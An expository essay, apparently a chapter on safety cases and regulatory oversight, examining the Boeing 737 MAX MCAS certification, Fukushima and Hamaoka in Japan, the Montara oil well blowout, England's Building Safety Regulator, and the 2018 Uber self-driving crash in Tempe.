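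Much of what follows comes from two inquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines the certification at the FAA's request, and was written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Its judgements are harsher, but it quotes extensively from Boeing's records.

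### What MCAS did

The 737 dates from 1967. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and placed them differently. In some conditions this made the aircraft less stable, and its nose could rise as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

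MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. After the pilots corrected this, MCAS could reset and push the nose down again. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues.

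On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had used the cut-out switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before crashing into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

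Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, yet some people blamed the pilots. The captains in both crashes had each flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The crew on the flight to Jakarta saved the aircraft, but the two qualified pilots regained control only with a third pilot's help.

### Four seconds

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated falsely. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move just over 1 degree in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome.

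The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to notice a fault and three to react. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and deliberately waits before correcting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the three seconds in guidance from 1968, when crews constantly watched the autopilot, but found no studies to support the figure. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so Boeing didn't have to defend its assumption.

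In Boeing's own simulator tests, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but in November 2012 one Boeing test pilot took more than ten. He found the result "catastrophic" because he couldn't stop the aircraft from going too fast.

Boeing's safety assessment rated an MCAS malfunction "hazardous", one level below catastrophic. Engineers normally allow a hazardous failure about once in 10 million flying hours. The rating depended on how quickly pilots reacted. If Boeing had assumed a pilot who took ten seconds to react, it would have had to meet the target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flying hours, which would have been very hard with one sensor.

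Even the easier target was met only with a generous calculation. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000, a figure for how often an aircraft flies in an unusual part of its operating range. With that discount, the failure itself could happen once in 10,000 hours:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating this kind of risk. It is also hard to see why the figure should reduce the estimated risk, because a false reading could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, and both crashes happened within minutes of take-off.

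### The redesign

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. A control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because the air pushes on it less. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

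Boeing didn't update its safety assessment to match. The assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, under which MCAS operated only at high speed. Revision D extended it to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. As with the petrol tank's new pumps, the analysis described an earlier system. Boeing's engineers thought the old assessment was enough because they considered high speed the critical case. But an aircraft flying slowly is often near the ground, where pilots have little height to recover from a dive.

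Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. But if pilots correct slightly too little each time, the errors add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that MCAS moves the stabiliser 2 degrees each time and the pilots reverse 1.8 degrees. The stabiliser would be 0.2 degrees out of position after one activation and 4 degrees out after 20.

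Boeing's analysis of how failures combine could also have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. But Boeing examined only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one gave no reading and the other gave a false one. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added the software. MCAS made a single false reading much more dangerous, and one failure is far more likely than two. If each sensor failed independently once in 100,000 hours, a given sensor would fail 100,000 times as often as both would in the same hour.

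Nobody assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing spread the analysis over several documents and reused parts of the assessment for the previous 737.

### Boeing's 1,500 and the FAA's 45

The employees who acted for the FAA were called authorised representatives. Under FAA rules, they were supposed to be free from undue pressure, but Boeing employed them and a Boeing vice president ran their organisation. It had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. That office had to cover the 747, 767, 777 and 787 as well as the 737.

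Representatives with a question first had to try to resolve it within Boeing's organisation. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented FAA method, and they had to submit a summary of the conversation afterwards.

The FAA was supposed to keep the riskier work, including safety-critical and novel designs. It originally kept 59 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had only 12 of 91. The work it later handed to Boeing included the safety documents related to MCAS.

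It therefore mattered whether the FAA thought MCAS was new. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. They warned in their notes that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing wanted pilots to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money.

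The House committee accepted that the description was technically accurate, and that Boeing had called MCAS new in some of the information it gave the FAA. Boeing's engineers may have believed that MCAS wasn't really new, because a military tanker already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have clearly pointed out MCAS to the FAA's technical staff.

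In March 2016, a few hours after the two managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

### Questions that stayed inside Boeing

People at Boeing had noticed most of the problems with MCAS before the aircraft entered service.

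| Date | What someone found or asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Boeing recorded the result but never gave it to the FAA |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to one faulty sensor | MCAS went into service using one sensor |
| June 2016 | An adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the reading was faulty | A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down |
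| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue | A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position |

At least four authorised representatives knew about the simulator result, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. This is a problem for Leveson's argument that a developer who follows a prescribed process can't leave out negative evidence. Boeing was working under detailed certification rules that still allowed it to withhold an important test result.

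Pressure may have discouraged representatives from speaking up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures don't show how often pressure changed a decision. The exchanges in the table suggest that some of the silence arose more simply, when a colleague gave a reassuring answer and nobody checked it.

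### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't. MCAS still relied on one sensor, so safety still depended on pilots recognising the problem in time, even though the crash had given the FAA a strong reason to doubt that they would.

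One crash doesn't usually prove that a design is dangerous. Worldwide, airliners were having about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. If the MAX had made 250,000 flights by its first crash (an invented figure), an aircraft with an average accident rate would have had about a 9 per cent chance of a fatal crash over the same number of flights, so bad luck was possible. But the FAA also had evidence of the cause. Once investigators knew that a false sensor reading had repeatedly forced the nose down, the important question was how often sensors fail, which the FAA couldn't work out from the MAX's accident rate so far.

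The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review didn't examine this period in depth but recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk and chooses temporary measures after a fatal accident.

### Was delegation to blame?

Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work to manufacturers, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and a regulator would need far more staff to do everything itself. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

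Supporters of delegation could also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights in a typical year. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, cited this record in May 2019, after both MAX crashes.

The record is good evidence that the aviation system as a whole was working, but weaker evidence that delegation worked as Boeing and the FAA practised it on the MAX. The FAA fully introduced the current form of delegation only in 2009, so many of the aircraft flying in those years had been certified under earlier arrangements. The House committee noted that Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under the new programme and regulators grounded both. Two aircraft are a small sample, though, and the committee accepted that delegation didn't explain all their problems. It also accused the FAA of regulatory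 capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it oversees.

More work by the FAA might not have been enough. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after its batteries caught fire. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment hadn't considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission. An FAA engineer who checked the four-second assumption in the MAX assessment would have found it in the FAA's own guidance.

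The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This seems likely for MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, which Boeing's own representative had questioned. The review considered extensive delegation safe if the regulator stays closely involved. With the MAX, the FAA didn't understand MCAS well enough to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. A regulator that depends on the manufacturer to point out what is new can easily delegate work it should have kept.

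The review recommended more experienced FAA engineers, and protection for representatives who contact them directly. It also recommended that manufacturers have safety specialists who are independent of the designers and can change a design. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations, but the review pointed out that regulations for complex aircraft can't anticipate every way in which systems might interact. The recommended measures would help with this problem, which more rules can't solve.

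Nobody was required to report the result of the ten-second simulator test, and the House committee argued for a duty to disclose results like it. But even with such a duty, one of the FAA's 24 engineers would have had to find the result among the many long documents produced for the MAX's certification and realise what it meant.

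## What happens when a regulator cannot or will not challenge an operator?

A regulator may fail to challenge an operator because it lacks capacity (staff, skill, information or legal power) or because it is captured, meaning that it could challenge the operator but prefers not to. The FAA had few engineers to oversee Boeing, and the House committee also accused it of serving the industry.

A regulator that cannot challenge an operator and one that will not are hard to tell apart from outside, because both grant approvals with few questions asked. Finding out what the regulator knew helps to distinguish them. If officials knew about a danger and let the operator carry on, a shortage of staff explains little. The remedies also differ. Hiring engineers doesn't help if their managers don't want objections, and an independent regulator with too few engineers will still approve things it doesn't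 understand.

### Fukushima and the design basis

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran on Japan's Pacific coast. The three working reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat, so emergency diesel generators took over to power the cooling. Within an hour a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the wiring. The fuel in all three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a report by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes it as the worst accident at a nuclear plant since Chernobyl.

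No nuclear plant can withstand everything, so engineers build it to a *design basis*, the set of conditions, such as a flood of a certain height, that it must withstand safely. Much of the remaining safety analysis then depends on the design basis. TEPCO's main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the design tsunami was much lower than that. The analysis could therefore assume that the generators would stay dry and treat them as independent backups, and nobody had to work out what would happen if water came in. The emergency manual also assumed that operators would still be able to read their instruments.

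Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years, and each of its two generators fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a given year is

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

If a tsunami high enough to flood both generators comes once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose all power about 100 times as often as the calculation predicts. A third generator in the same basement would reduce the calculated risk to 1 in 10 million, but the tsunami would flood it too.

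### Nine years of warnings

In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters judged that an earthquake causing a large tsunami could happen anywhere along the trench off the Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake would produce a tsunami of about 15.7 metres at the plant. According to *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)* ("Lessons of Fukushima"), by the campaign group Greenpeace, company officials dismissed this study as "unrealistic". TEPCO did not tell the regulator that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres until four days before one did.

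| | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami that the plant was designed to withstand | 5.7 m |
| Ground under the main buildings | 10 m |
| TEPCO's 2008 calculation | About 15.7 m |
| Flood level at the plant in 2011 | About 14 m |

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), therefore lacked an important piece of information for three years, but it knew enough to ask for it. Japan's parliament set up a commission that interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) concludes that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave TEPCO no specific instructions. NISA kept no records of its evaluations of the tsunami defences and published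 nothing about them, so outsiders had no chance to object.

NISA also told operators that they didn't need to consider a station blackout (the loss of all power), because one was improbable and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report explaining why they didn't need to. A regulator normally looks for flaws in an operator's argument, but NISA chose the conclusion and asked operators to argue for it. The commission got the evidence only by using its legal powers, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

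The same thing happened with earthquakes. After new guidelines came out in 2006, NISA told operators to check their plants against them. TEPCO's deadline was June 2009, but the company moved it to January 2016 on its own. In 2009 NISA accepted an interim report on one reactor that covered the building and only seven of the reactor's many other important safety items. By March 2011 TEPCO had added none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that later melted down.

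### Why NISA went along

NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It was also committed to the idea that existing plants were safe, and a stricter rule would have implied that they weren't. TEPCO worried that new rules might interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Officials and managers could all have believed sincerely in nuclear safety and still have had reasons to avoid stricter rules.

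The commission called the accident "manmade" and the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also thought the regulators' lack of expertise had led to their capture. This is plausible, since officials who can't judge a technical claim have to ask the company, and over time they may get used to accepting the answer. If so, inability and unwillingness to challenge an operator can't be completely separated, even at Fukushima.

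Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the commission's chairman, also blamed Japanese culture in his foreword, including "our reluctance to question authority". That explanation seems less convincing than the commission's evidence about lobbying and the ministry's conflicting duties, which would be problems in any country. According to The Japan Times, the IAEA warned that some of the factors behind the accident were not unique to Japan.

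The IAEA criticised the tsunami estimates early on, according to the headline of a 2011 Los Angeles Times article, *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say*. According to International Business Times, the IAEA's final report said that Japan had not done enough to protect the plant although the authorities knew of the threat, and that TEPCO had failed to act on warnings.

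Japanese courts have disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the tsunami. In lawsuits by evacuees, three of four high court rulings held the state liable. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, mainly because a sea wall built for the tsunami predicted from the 2002 assessment would probably not have kept out the much larger real one. A month later the Tokyo District Court found that TEPCO's executives could have foreseen the danger and ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025. The criminal courts acquitted the executives who stood trial, and the Supreme Court made the last acquittals final in March 2025.

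These rulings don't settle whether NISA did its job, because a regulator needs much weaker grounds to ask a company to move a generator than a court needs to convict someone or make them pay trillions of yen. The Supreme Court's point about the sea wall is also limited. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working after the tsunami, and Units 5 and 6 escaped core damage. Both reactors were already shut down for inspection, which made them easier to cool, but their survival suggests that the plant needed dry electrical equipment more than a perfect wall.

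### Hamaoka: a new regulator and false data

Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. To restart reactors, operators had to show that they met stricter rules. Chubu Electric applied to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, about 200 km south-west of Tokyo, in 2014 and 2015. The plant is in the expected focal zone of a huge earthquake, and The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data* cites a government forecast of an 87 per cent chance of a powerful one in the area.

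Much therefore depended on the *design basis ground motion*, the strongest shaking engineers must plan for. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. In September 2023 the NRA approved an estimate of 1,200 gal, a little more than the acceleration due to gravity, according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

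Chubu's employees had instead chosen the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. The committee had too few records to judge the other 17.

A reviewer could easily miss this. Suppose, using invented figures, that honest simulations of a site average 1,300 gal, with a standard deviation of 150. The average of 20 random simulations would have a standard error of 150 ÷ √20, or about 34 gal. It would be 1,200 or lower only about once in 700 tries. But about a quarter of individual simulations would be below 1,200, so an employee who ran 100 could easily find 19 that, together with the chosen wave, averaged 1,200. Every wave in the application would be a real result,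 and the set would look ordinary. To guard against this, the regulator would have to see all 100 simulations or choose the 20 sets of conditions itself.

The NRA learned about the problem from a whistleblower in February 2025. Its staff interviewed the whistleblower and questioned Chubu in several meetings, and the company admitted the misconduct that December (The Japan News, *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal*, 2026). The NRA suspended its review the same month, and in January 2026 its chairman said it would scrap the existing screenings.

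The NRA behaved very differently from NISA, pursuing the tip even though the government wanted to revive nuclear power. But it had already approved the false estimate, more than nine years after Chubu first applied, and might never have discovered that it was false without the whistleblower. This suggests that Japan had largely fixed the regulator's unwillingness to challenge operators, but not its dependence on them for information. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, told The Japan News that such specialised data may have been open to misconduct because Chubu didn't check it properly itself (*Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026).

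The committee also found that employees felt under pressure from senior managers about delays in the restart. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the falsification began by about 2012, before there was an application to review, so the NRA's slow review could not have started it. Whistleblowers raised the problem inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. If either report had reached the NRA, the regulator could have found the problem before it approved the estimate.

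Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. In November the industry ministry ordered it to improve its business, and the company penalised 13 people, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. The NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories, according to Japanese media cited by 张 (2026) in a Chinese news report of 1 December, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*. 张 expected the authorities to sanction Chubu before the end of the year.

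### Montara: four barriers, none of them tested

The Montara oil field is in the Timor Sea, about 250 km off Australia's north-west coast. Early on 21 August 2009, oil and gas shot out of one of its wells and hit the underside of a drilling rig. All 69 people on board escaped unhurt, but the well leaked for ten weeks until the operator, PTTEP Australasia, managed to drill another well into it, 2.6 km below the seabed.

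The *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (Borthwick, 2010) explains that engineers prevent blowouts by always having more than one barrier between the oil and the surface. PTTEP had drilled the well and suspended it in March, planning to finish it later. It thought it had left several barriers in place.

| Barrier | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Cement at the bottom of the steel casing | Fluid had probably spoiled the cement, and nobody pressure-tested it |
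| Inner cap on the casing | Nobody tested it after installation, and its manufacturer had not designed it to stop a blowout |
| Outer cap | Nobody had installed it |
| Fluid inside the well | Staff wrongly believed that it was heavy enough to hold the oil down |

When the rig returned in August, the crew found the outer cap missing and the threads beneath it corroded. They removed the inner cap to clean the threads, and a manager decided not to put it back. The rig moved on to other work. This left only the bad cement to hold back the oil, and the cement failed 15 hours later.

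PTTEP's daily drilling report clearly recorded what had gone wrong with the cement, and the problem would have been easy to fix. A pressure test would have been a cheap and routine next step. Borthwick concluded that PTTEP hadn't come within a "bulls roar" of sensible practice and was mainly to blame.

### Who was supposed to check the well

Australia had an offshore safety case regime, which Wilkinson helped to build. The National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) ran it and was responsible for the health and safety of people on rigs and platforms, but it didn't examine the integrity of wells. State and territory authorities were responsible for that, and they approved a separate document, the well operations management plan. For Montara, the authority was the Northern Territory's Department of Resources.

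This division left the well, the most dangerous thing on the site, outside the safety regulator's work. Some people told the inquiry that NOPSA could and should have looked at the well anyway, since the drilling programme tied the rig and the platform together. Borthwick thought NOPSA's decision was reasonable given each regulator's role, but he agreed that the roles should change. Three earlier reports had recommended this, as had a government commission on regulation four months before the blowout.

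The department effectively had one person doing the work, and Borthwick thought that person had limited ability to do it. When PTTEP asked to use the caps instead of a cement plug, the department gave preliminary approval in 30 minutes, although it had no real experience with such caps. Its oversight consisted mostly of reading daily drilling reports and emails, and Borthwick called it little more than a "tick and flick" exercise. The department seems to have lacked skill more than information, since the drilling reports recorded the trouble with the cement.

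In July 2009 the department also approved a drilling programme that would leave the well open to the air for at least 36 hours with only one barrier. PTTEP departed from the programme by taking the cap off early and not telling the department. But the well blew out after 15 hours, less than half the time the department had approved, so keeping to the programme might not have prevented the accident. PTTEP's own standards required it to test the cement, which probably would have prevented the blowout.

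The regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told the inquiry that they would probably not have approved this programme, though they said so with the benefit of hindsight. Still, Borthwick found that the Victorian regulator inspected, audited and examined plans much more vigorously than the department did under the same kind of flexible rules, which suggests that the rules weren't the main problem. He thought the department had misunderstood them. When a company may choose its own methods, the regulator has to ask more questions than it would under fixed rules, but the department asked fewer.

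Weak capacity doesn't fully explain Montara either. Borthwick wrote that the relationship between the department and PTTEP had become "far too comfortable", and that PTTEP treated the department as a soft touch. The authorities that checked wells also had to promote the industry, much like the ministry above NISA. But the inquiry found no sign that the department knowingly let an unsafe well pass, since it had never put itself in a position to know whether the well was safe.

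The Northern Territory government at first defended its department, telling the inquiry an audit had confirmed that all the department's approvals met the legal requirements. Borthwick rejected this. In its *Northern Territory Submissions on Chapter 3 of the Draft Report* (2010), the government complained that one of his draft findings was "couched in prejudicial terms" and asked him to delete the word "unfortunately". By November its minister, Vatskalis (2010), accepted that the department should have acted more diligently and supported handing the work to a single national regulator.

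### What Australia changed

Borthwick recommended one independent authority for safety, well integrity and the environment, with government departments left to promote the industry. He wanted some minimum requirements, such as two tested barriers whenever a company suspends a well. A company that wanted to do something else would have to convince the regulator that it was at least as safe. He didn't want a return to detailed rules, which he thought could be obscure and stifle new technology.

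Borthwick had written that the framework relied too much on the operator doing the right thing and didn't have enough margin for safety. The federal resources minister, Martin Ferguson, defended the regime. Scoop quotes him as saying that it was good and effective, and that the operator and the regulator had failed to follow it. Borthwick's view seems right, because a regime that works only when both the operator and the regulator are competent gives little protection when it is most needed.

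The government did much of what Borthwick wanted. Responsibility for wells moved to the national safety regulator in 2011, and from January 2012 a new body, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority, covered all three areas. By 2017 the government had implemented the 92 recommendations it had accepted, according to the Australian Government's *Montara Commission of Inquiry* (2017). A single regulator can't assume that another agency is checking the well, although it can still lack good engineers.

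### Britain's high-rise buildings

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. After a review by Judith Hackitt, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, the Building Safety Act 2022 extended safety cases to high-rise housing in England. The person or organisation responsible for a building must assess the risks of fire and structural collapse and write a safety case report. The new Building Safety Regulator then calls in buildings one group at a time and decides whether to issue a certificate. According to Chambers and Partners' *A year of transition for the Building Safety Regulator*, the first to be called in include buildings over 30 metres with at least 11 homes and those with a type of combustible cladding.

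The regulator is willing to refuse applications. It has called in nearly 2,000 buildings since April 2024, and by the time it announced a change of approach it had refused 66 per cent of that year's applications, according to Inside Housing's *BSR changing approach to building assessment certificates after two-thirds refused*. It often refused them because applicants concentrated on complying with the process instead of managing safety effectively. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about military safety cases in 2009.

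But the assessments were taking twice as long as the regulator had expected, and refusing an application creates more work. Suppose that two-thirds of applicants fail the first time and that 80 per cent pass on each later attempt. The average building then needs

1 + (2/3 × 1/0.8) ≈ 1.8 assessments

so 2,000 buildings would need about 3,700. If applicants did no better on later attempts, they would need 6,000. A regulator with a fixed number of staff can meet this demand by helping people write better applications or by accepting worse ones.

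The regulator says it is doing the former. It promised clearer guidance and simpler criteria, and said it would call in new buildings only when necessary until it had improved the process. Much of this is sensible. Residents manage more than 2,000 of the high-rise buildings themselves, often as volunteers, and Inside Housing reports that many have struggled with the requirements. Safety case regimes began with nuclear and oil companies that employed their own engineers. A retired teacher who chairs a residents' company has to hire someone to write the safety case, may not be able to judge its quality, and passes the bill on to the neighbours.

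The regulator's other main job is to approve building work on high-rises before it starts, and a shortage of capacity there can itself be dangerous. As of July 2025, approvals took an average of 36 weeks, against a target of 12. Flammable cladding stays on a building while the regulator checks the plans to replace it. Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* reports a House of Lords committee's warning that the delays had left residents in unsafe buildings for longer.

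The Building Safety Regulator has shown signs of improvement, making more than 700 decisions on building work in the last quarter of 2025, up from just over 200 in the first. Its *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives an approval rate of up to 85 per cent for applications to fix existing buildings. For this work, the regulator has 176 staff and 506 outside specialists, including 135 structural engineers, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals*. But the same July 2026 data show only 368 decisions in 12 weeks. In October, Loc's *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (2026) reported that approvals were taking 33 weeks and that the number of buildings waiting for cladding work had risen to 4,697.

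A higher approval rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that applicants now send in better plans or that assessors under pressure to clear a backlog ask fewer questions. The Northern Territory's department approved PTTEP's caps in half an hour, which would have scored very well on both speed and approval rate.

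## How did safety arguments for self-driving cars fail at Uber and Cruise?

No regulator approved Uber's tests of self-driving cars in Arizona, because the state didn't require an application. On 18 March 2018, one of the test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Five years later in San Francisco, where companies did need permits, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit an injured pedestrian and dragged her along the street.

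Both cars relied partly on learned software, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out every rule. Investigators found no broken component in either car.

### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report on the Uber crash, includes a timeline from the car's data. The car was travelling at 44 mph when it detected the woman, about 350 feet ahead.

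| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
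| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. One position gives no direction of travel, so the software usually treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to produce a track, it predicted that she would follow her lane and move alongside the car instead of across its path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for jaywalking.

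Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed harder or more sudden braking than the software normally allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would sound an alarm and slow gently, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

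Uber was worried about false alarms. This was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking.

The one-second delay in braking probably did less harm than what happened in the four seconds before it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Even if it had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39, because Uber limited how suddenly braking could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions. In Uber's own simulation, the new version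 identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided her.

The Volvo came with its own automatic braking, but Uber had disabled it during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had a commercial interest in the result. But a British research centre also tested the standard car on a closed course, and it either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

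### Would the operator step in?

Uber's tests therefore depended on the claim that the operator would notice a software failure and take over in time. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

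Uber had evidence against its claim. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Research on automation has also consistently found that people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber still cut the number of people in each car from two to one in autumn 2017 so that it could run more cars.

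A safety case that relies on human operators to catch the software's mistakes needs evidence that they will, just as it needs evidence for any other safety measure. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles. If operators catch 99 per cent of these mistakes, one gets through every million miles. If they look away a third of the time and miss every mistake that happens then, one gets through about every 30,000 miles. Uber could have estimated how often its operators looked away by watching a random sample of the videos it already had.

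Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. The company had a list of core values and some sensible rules for operators, but the NTSB's account describes nothing like a structured argument that the tests were safe.

Nobody outside Uber required a safety case. Arizona's main condition for testing, under a 2015 order, was that a person inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but didn't require them or evaluate their adequacy. Uber submitted its first assessment eight months after the crash. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued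 62 testing permits. Arizona suspended Uber's tests but at that point still allowed other companies to test in the same way.

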